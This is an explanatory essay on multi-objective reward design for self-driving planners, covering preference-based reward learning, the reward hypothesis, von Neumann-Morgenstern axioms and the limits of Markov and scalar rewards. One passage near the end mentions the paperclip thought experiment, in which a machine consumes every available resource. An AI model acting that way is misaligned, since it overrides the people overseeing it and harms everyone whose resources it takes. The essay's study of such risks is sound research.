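People often find it easier to say which of two trips is better than to put a number on either. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use such comparisons to learn a reward with several components. A teacher sees two short stretches of behaviour, A and B, together with a set of weights, and says which is better if those weights apply. A network learns a reward vector for each step that makes the teacher's answers likely, under the formula

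chance of preferring A = exp(**w**·**R**ₐ) / [exp(**w**·**R**ₐ) + exp(**w**·**R**ᵦ)]

**w** holds the weights, and **R**ₐ and **R**ᵦ are the total predicted rewards for the two stretches. The chance is 50% if the weighted totals are equal and rises to 88% if A's is higher by 2. The policy then trains on the learned rewards and takes the weights as an input.

The method therefore learns the objectives but not their relative weights. It could help when an objective is missing or poorly approximated, because nobody has to write a formula for an objective such as comfort, but it does not correct poorly chosen weights.

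Mu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated three-lane highway, with objectives for speed, keeping to the right-hand lane and avoiding collisions. The method achieved a higher average weighted return and hypervolume than the same learning algorithm trained on the true rewards. They think training on the true rewards led the agent to concentrate on speed early on, while learning from comparisons led to a better balance between the objectives.

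However, no people took part. The teacher was a program that calculated each answer from the true rewards, so the comparisons couldn't contain any information that the rewards lacked. Any advantage must come from making the problem easier to learn. The program also answered every comparison under ten different sets of weights, without mistakes. A person would struggle to say which of two drives is better if speed counts for 30%, lane position for 20% and safety for 50%. Mu and colleagues prove that, in principle, questions about one objective at a time are enough to identify the whole Pareto front. Those questions are easier to answer, but they only establish dominance, so the answers would show that "Edge out" beats "Edge out and brake hard" but not whether it beats "Wait".

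Other methods infer a reward, or the weights on its terms, from recordings of good drivers. Abouelazm and colleagues note that these methods need a lot of computing and varied data. Knox and colleagues add that nobody can measure a learned reward's accuracy without knowing the true reward. Most of Knox and colleagues' checks still apply to learned rewards, so a designer can at least test whether a learned reward ranks staying parked above crashing.

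### Letting users choose

A designer can also let the user set some of the weights. This is easy if the policy takes weights as an input, because changing them needs no retraining. For example, Mu and colleagues suggest raising the weight on safety in bad weather. DrivoR allows a similar adjustment when it combines its predicted scores.

Such a policy has to learn many ways of driving instead of one. GIGAFLOW, another planner from 2025, trained with randomly varied reward weights, and its developers then chose the weights that produced the best driving. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan with reacting traffic after a trillion training steps. Jaeger and colleagues got 93.1 from the version of CaRL tuned to that benchmark, with a thousandth as many steps. They suggest that learning so many ways of driving may take more training steps, though the two systems used similar amounts of computing because GIGAFLOW's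 simulator is much faster.

Tesla already lets drivers choose between speed profiles, but how these change its planner is not public. A faster profile could change a weight, relax a limit or raise the target speed. Behind the van, a higher target speed might matter only once the road was clear, whereas a higher weight on progress could make the car pull out into a smaller gap.

The choice of profile also affects people other than the person who makes it. Knox and colleagues count pedestrians, cyclists, people in other cars and local residents among those whose interests a driving reward should reflect. A passenger who accepts a rougher ride to save time bears most of the discomfort, but accepting a higher risk of collision also endangers the cyclist in the next lane. A designer could therefore let users trade comfort against time but not let them change the collision limit.

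## Whether a single reward is enough

CaRL's reward combines several objectives into one number, and some researchers hold that one number is always enough. Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single-number reward, as Taha recounts in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. If this *reward hypothesis* is true, a single reward can capture any goal a designer could have, however many objectives it involves.

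### The argument for the hypothesis

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what would have to be true for the hypothesis to hold. The argument has three premises:

1. A goal amounts to preferences over outcomes, including gambles between outcomes.
2. If the preferences are consistent, one number per outcome, its *utility*, represents them. One gamble is better than another exactly when its average utility is higher.
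3. A designer can write that utility as a sum of rewards, one for each step.

The second premise is a theorem from the 1940s by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Preferences count as consistent if they meet four conditions, called axioms:

| Axiom | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
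| Independence | If A is better than B, a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C |
| Continuity | If A is better than B, and B than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |

Continuity allows us to assign numbers to preferences. Suppose a passenger prefers passing the van safely to waiting, and waiting to crashing. We assign the safe pass a utility of 1 and the crash a utility of 0. If the passenger would accept a crash risk of up to one in a million to pass rather than wait, waiting has a utility of 0.999999. Knox and colleagues find their indifference point by reversing this reasoning, starting from the reward and working out the risk.

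The axioms don't require a weighted sum of the objectives. If each row of the van table is an outcome, its utility can be the product of its scores, so a planner that maximizes a single number can choose Edge out.

The independence axiom rules out applying a nonlinear rule to averages, as the SER criterion does. In the earlier example, where utility is the smaller of two totals, (4, 0) and (0, 4) are each worth 0. Under SER, a coin toss between them is worth 2, because the average is (2, 2), but a coin toss between (0, 4) and itself is still worth 0. Mixing each of two equally good outcomes with (0, 4) therefore makes them unequal, which violates independence. ESR, which applies the rule to each outcome before averaging, satisfies all four axioms.

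### Outcomes that people can't rank

Completeness allows a person to be indifferent between two options, but it rules out being unable to compare them. Bowling and colleagues illustrate indifference with someone who is equally happy with an apple or a banana. They contrast this with having no preference at all between two things, as might happen with justice and mercy.

A small improvement can distinguish indifference from incomparability. If a resident is indifferent between the train line that would shorten journeys and the view it would spoil, cutting another minute from the journey should make them prefer the line. If they still have no preference, they haven't ranked the two. Dominance likewise leaves Wait, Edge out and Overtake unranked against each other. Giving each option a single number can't reproduce this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. *Three Dogmas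 of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accepts that a reward can therefore encode only goals that make all options comparable.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that completeness, the assumption that any two options can be compared, fails for living things, because evolution fills different niches with organisms that nobody can rank, such as grass and grasshoppers. This seems a weak objection for planners, because the planner in a car behind a van has to choose an action, whereas nothing has to choose between being grass and being a grasshopper. Still, having to choose doesn't create a preference. A patient who can't rank two treatments may pick one now and the other next time, and a designer who needs a complete ranking may have to add a preference that the patient never had.

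The first premise is also open to doubt, because some goals concern what could have happened. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of requiring that an agent always be able to return to its starting state, whether or not it ever does. A designer might likewise want a car to edge out only while it can still get back behind the van. For one known road, the designer could list the positions from which the car can't get back and penalise them. But Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward captures such a goal in every environment.

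### Infinitely bad outcomes and limits on averages

Strict priority breaks continuity. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe alternative. If a passenger sees a crash this way, they prefer waiting to overtaking at any crash risk above zero, but prefer overtaking when the risk is exactly zero. No level of risk makes the two options equally good, so no number on the scale from 0 to 1 can represent the utility of waiting.

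Hausner showed in 1954 that, in this case, a list of numbers compared in strict order of priority can represent any preferences that satisfy the other three axioms. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two numbers are enough when there is one infinitely bad outcome. The first is the chance of avoiding that outcome, and the second is the expected utility if the agent avoids it. In their example, an agent gives up a high reward to take a safer route, but from a position where both routes are equally risky, it takes the one with more reward.

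Few people give avoiding a crash strict priority over everything else. Anyone who gets into a car accepts some risk of a crash to get somewhere. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that goals without any trade-off may be uncommon in practice, and that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. For example, suppose the crash risks of any two available policies are either equal or at least one in a million apart, and everything else is worth between 0 and 1. A crash penalty of more than a million then gives the same ranking as strict priority.

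Limits on averages cause a different problem. Suppose average safety must be at least 0.5. Edge out meets this limit and Overtake doesn't, so Edge out is better. Now mix each with Wait by a coin toss:

| Gamble | Average progress | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Edge out or Wait | 0.2 | 0.775 |
| Overtake or Wait | 0.5 | 0.55 |

Both gambles meet the limit, and the one with Overtake makes more progress, so the preference reverses, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues make the same point about constrained Markov decision processes, and Hamidi and Deacon apply it to an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a limit. The animal's best policy may be to choose at random whether to forage, doing so half the time. But any goal that a single reward can represent has a best policy without randomness.

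Defenders of independence would blame the limit here. If the coin flip rules out waiting, the car faces the original choice between Edge out and Overtake, but under the plan it now takes the action it had rejected. This objection is good for crash risk but weaker for fuel use.

### From one utility to a reward at each step

The third premise is easy to meet if preferences satisfy the four axioms and the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Each step's reward can then be the change in utility that the step causes, as in Kim and colleagues' method for ESR.

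However, computing such a reward may require a complete memory of the past. Most algorithms assume a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists exactly when preferences satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*. With all five, utility takes the form

utility of a step and what follows = reward for the step + γ × utility of what follows

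Here γ is between 0 and 1 and may differ from one kind of step to another. So a step can add a fixed amount and make everything after it matter less, but it can't reverse the ranking of what comes next. A utility equal to the smaller of two totals fails this condition. After a reward of (4, 0), a next reward of (0, 4) is better than another (4, 0), but after a reward of (0, 4) the ranking reverses.

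### Overtaking exactly one van

A Markov reward can fail when a car meets two vans on a trip. Suppose the car should overtake one van and wait behind the other, in either order, because overtaking both is too dangerous and waiting behind both is too slow. Let *a* be the extra reward for overtaking the first van instead of waiting, and *b* the extra reward for overtaking the second, after any discounting.

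| Plan | Total reward compared with waiting twice |
|---|---|
| Wait twice | 0 |
| Overtake only the first | *a* |
| Overtake only the second | *b* |
| Overtake both | *a* + *b* |

Overtaking only the first van beats overtaking both vans only if *b* is negative, and overtaking only the second beats overtaking both only if *a* is negative. But if *a* and *b* are both negative, waiting twice beats both acceptable plans, so no values of *a* and *b* work.

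This adapts a two-state example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021). Another of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward for a given task and environment or shows that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one rose as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

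A designer who only needs one particular plan to come out best does not have this problem. Setting *a* to 1 and *b* to −1 makes overtaking only the first van the best plan. Skalse and Abate show that every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward. They still prefer to define a task as a ranking of all policies, because a learning system often fails to find the best one. With *a* at 1 and *b* at −1, overtaking only the second van scores −1, the lowest of the four plans. If traffic stops the car from passing the first van, it will also wait behind the second, although overtaking only the second would have been just as good as the original plan.

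The problem goes away if the state records whether the car has already overtaken. The reward can then be 1 for the first overtake and −1 for the second, so either acceptable plan earns 1 and the other two earn 0. A *reward machine* automates this kind of record-keeping. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines as keeping just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward back into a Markov one, and extends them to noisy rewards.

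A vector reward is another solution. Suppose overtaking earns (1, 0) and waiting earns (0, 1), and a plan is acceptable if both totals are at least 1. Only the two plans that include both actions qualify, and the state needs no extra memory. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of policies that don't randomise, some vector reward characterises that set.

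Skalse and Abate also prove that if a rule ranks policies by their expected returns on several objectives, a single Markov reward on the same states can reproduce the ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. This excludes strict priority, maximin and maximisation under a limit, except in trivial cases. Adding memory helps when a nonlinear rule applies to each episode, as it does for the two vans, but not when the rule applies to expected returns, because it then conflicts with the axioms behind the second premise.

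Risk aversion is similar. A risk-averse person might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can produce a return equal to any of the standard risk-averse utilities of the original return for every possible sequence of states and actions, although a reward that depends on the whole history can.

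### "Reward is enough" and the reply

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make a different claim in *Reward is enough*, although Sutton is a co-author. They suggest that maximising a reward in a rich enough environment would produce the abilities associated with intelligence, such as perception, language and planning. A squirrel that only minimises hunger still has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals. The game-playing system AlphaZero received a reward only at the end of each game of Go, based on whether it won or lost, and learned openings, tactics and endgames without a separate objective for each. They suggest that even a reward for collecting round pebbles might lead an agent to study tides, invent tools or build a company.

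"Reward is enough" says little about conflicting objectives. It argues that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, and that multi-objective learning is a specialised problem whose solutions usually don't generalise.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that the vector is the general case, since a single reward is a vector with one entry. They object that weighted sums miss some compromises and that no single number represents strict priority. Both objections are correct, but the one about weighted sums doesn't refute Silver and colleagues' position, because their formal definition lets the environment use the whole history to produce the reward. Such a reward can represent any utility that satisfies the four axioms, including nonlinear and risk-averse ones. It can't represent strict priorities over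 gambles, limits on averages or incomplete rankings.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that one signal could not combine an animal's separate drives for food, water, safety and company, because these drives work on different timescales. Pain needs an immediate response, for example, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Their conclusion doesn't follow, because the weight on each drive can depend on the animal's state. Hamidi and Deacon, who reject the reward hypothesis for other reasons, accept that having several drives doesn't refute it.

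Their safety argument begins by comparing the pebble collector to a well-known thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips consumes every available resource. A vector reward would prevent this only if it included an objective that making paperclips would harm, and a designer could add the same term to a single reward. They argue more persuasively that people won't specify the right objectives at first and will later change their priorities. They therefore propose a cycle in which an agent learns policies for many trade-offs, a person or another system reviews the results, and the agent switches policy or learns a new objective.

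This argument is about how to work with a goal, whereas the reward hypothesis is about whether a reward can represent one. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, draw a similar distinction by comparing rewards to a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank behaviour in the same way. Abel and Ho separate what this language can represent from how convenient it is to use, and point out that Markov rewards are popular largely because they suit existing planning and learning algorithms.

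### What one number can't recover

Separate scores can be worth keeping even when a single reward represents a goal perfectly, because the weights may change. With equal weights, Overtake's scores of 1 for progress and 0.1 for the other objective combine to 0.55, the same as a candidate that scores 0.55 on both. If the weight on progress later drops to 0.2, Overtake's combined score falls to 0.28 while the other candidate's stays at 0.55. A planner that stored only the original combined scores can't calculate the new ones.

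Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees a utility function only for preferences that somebody already has and can state, so it doesn't help when the objectives' weights are unknown. Separate scores can also help when the rule for combining them is fixed. DrivoR did better when it learned each score separately than when it learned only the combined score.

Vamplew and colleagues describe an automated factory in which a parrot gets loose. The control system recognises an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damaged products and lost production. If it keeps these objectives separate and estimates its uncertainty, it can detect that it is uncertain which trade-off people would want, and then ask someone or shut down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, there may be no time for either, in which case the system has to act at once and report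 its choice for review.

A planner that scores actions on several objectives needs a rule for combining the scores before it can act. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with a vector of rewards must be able to make decisions from it, and Skalse and Abate include such a rule in their definition of the problem. For a finite list of candidates, any rule that ranks them all without cycles can be represented by giving each candidate a single number. The designer can give the worst candidate 1, the next worst 2, and so on. CLOVER already reduces its 64 score vectors to single numbers in its last step.

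Behind the van, a planner that ruled out actions only by dominance would still have Wait, Edge out and Overtake to choose from. If it picked one at random, it would pull out in front of the oncoming cars a third of the time.
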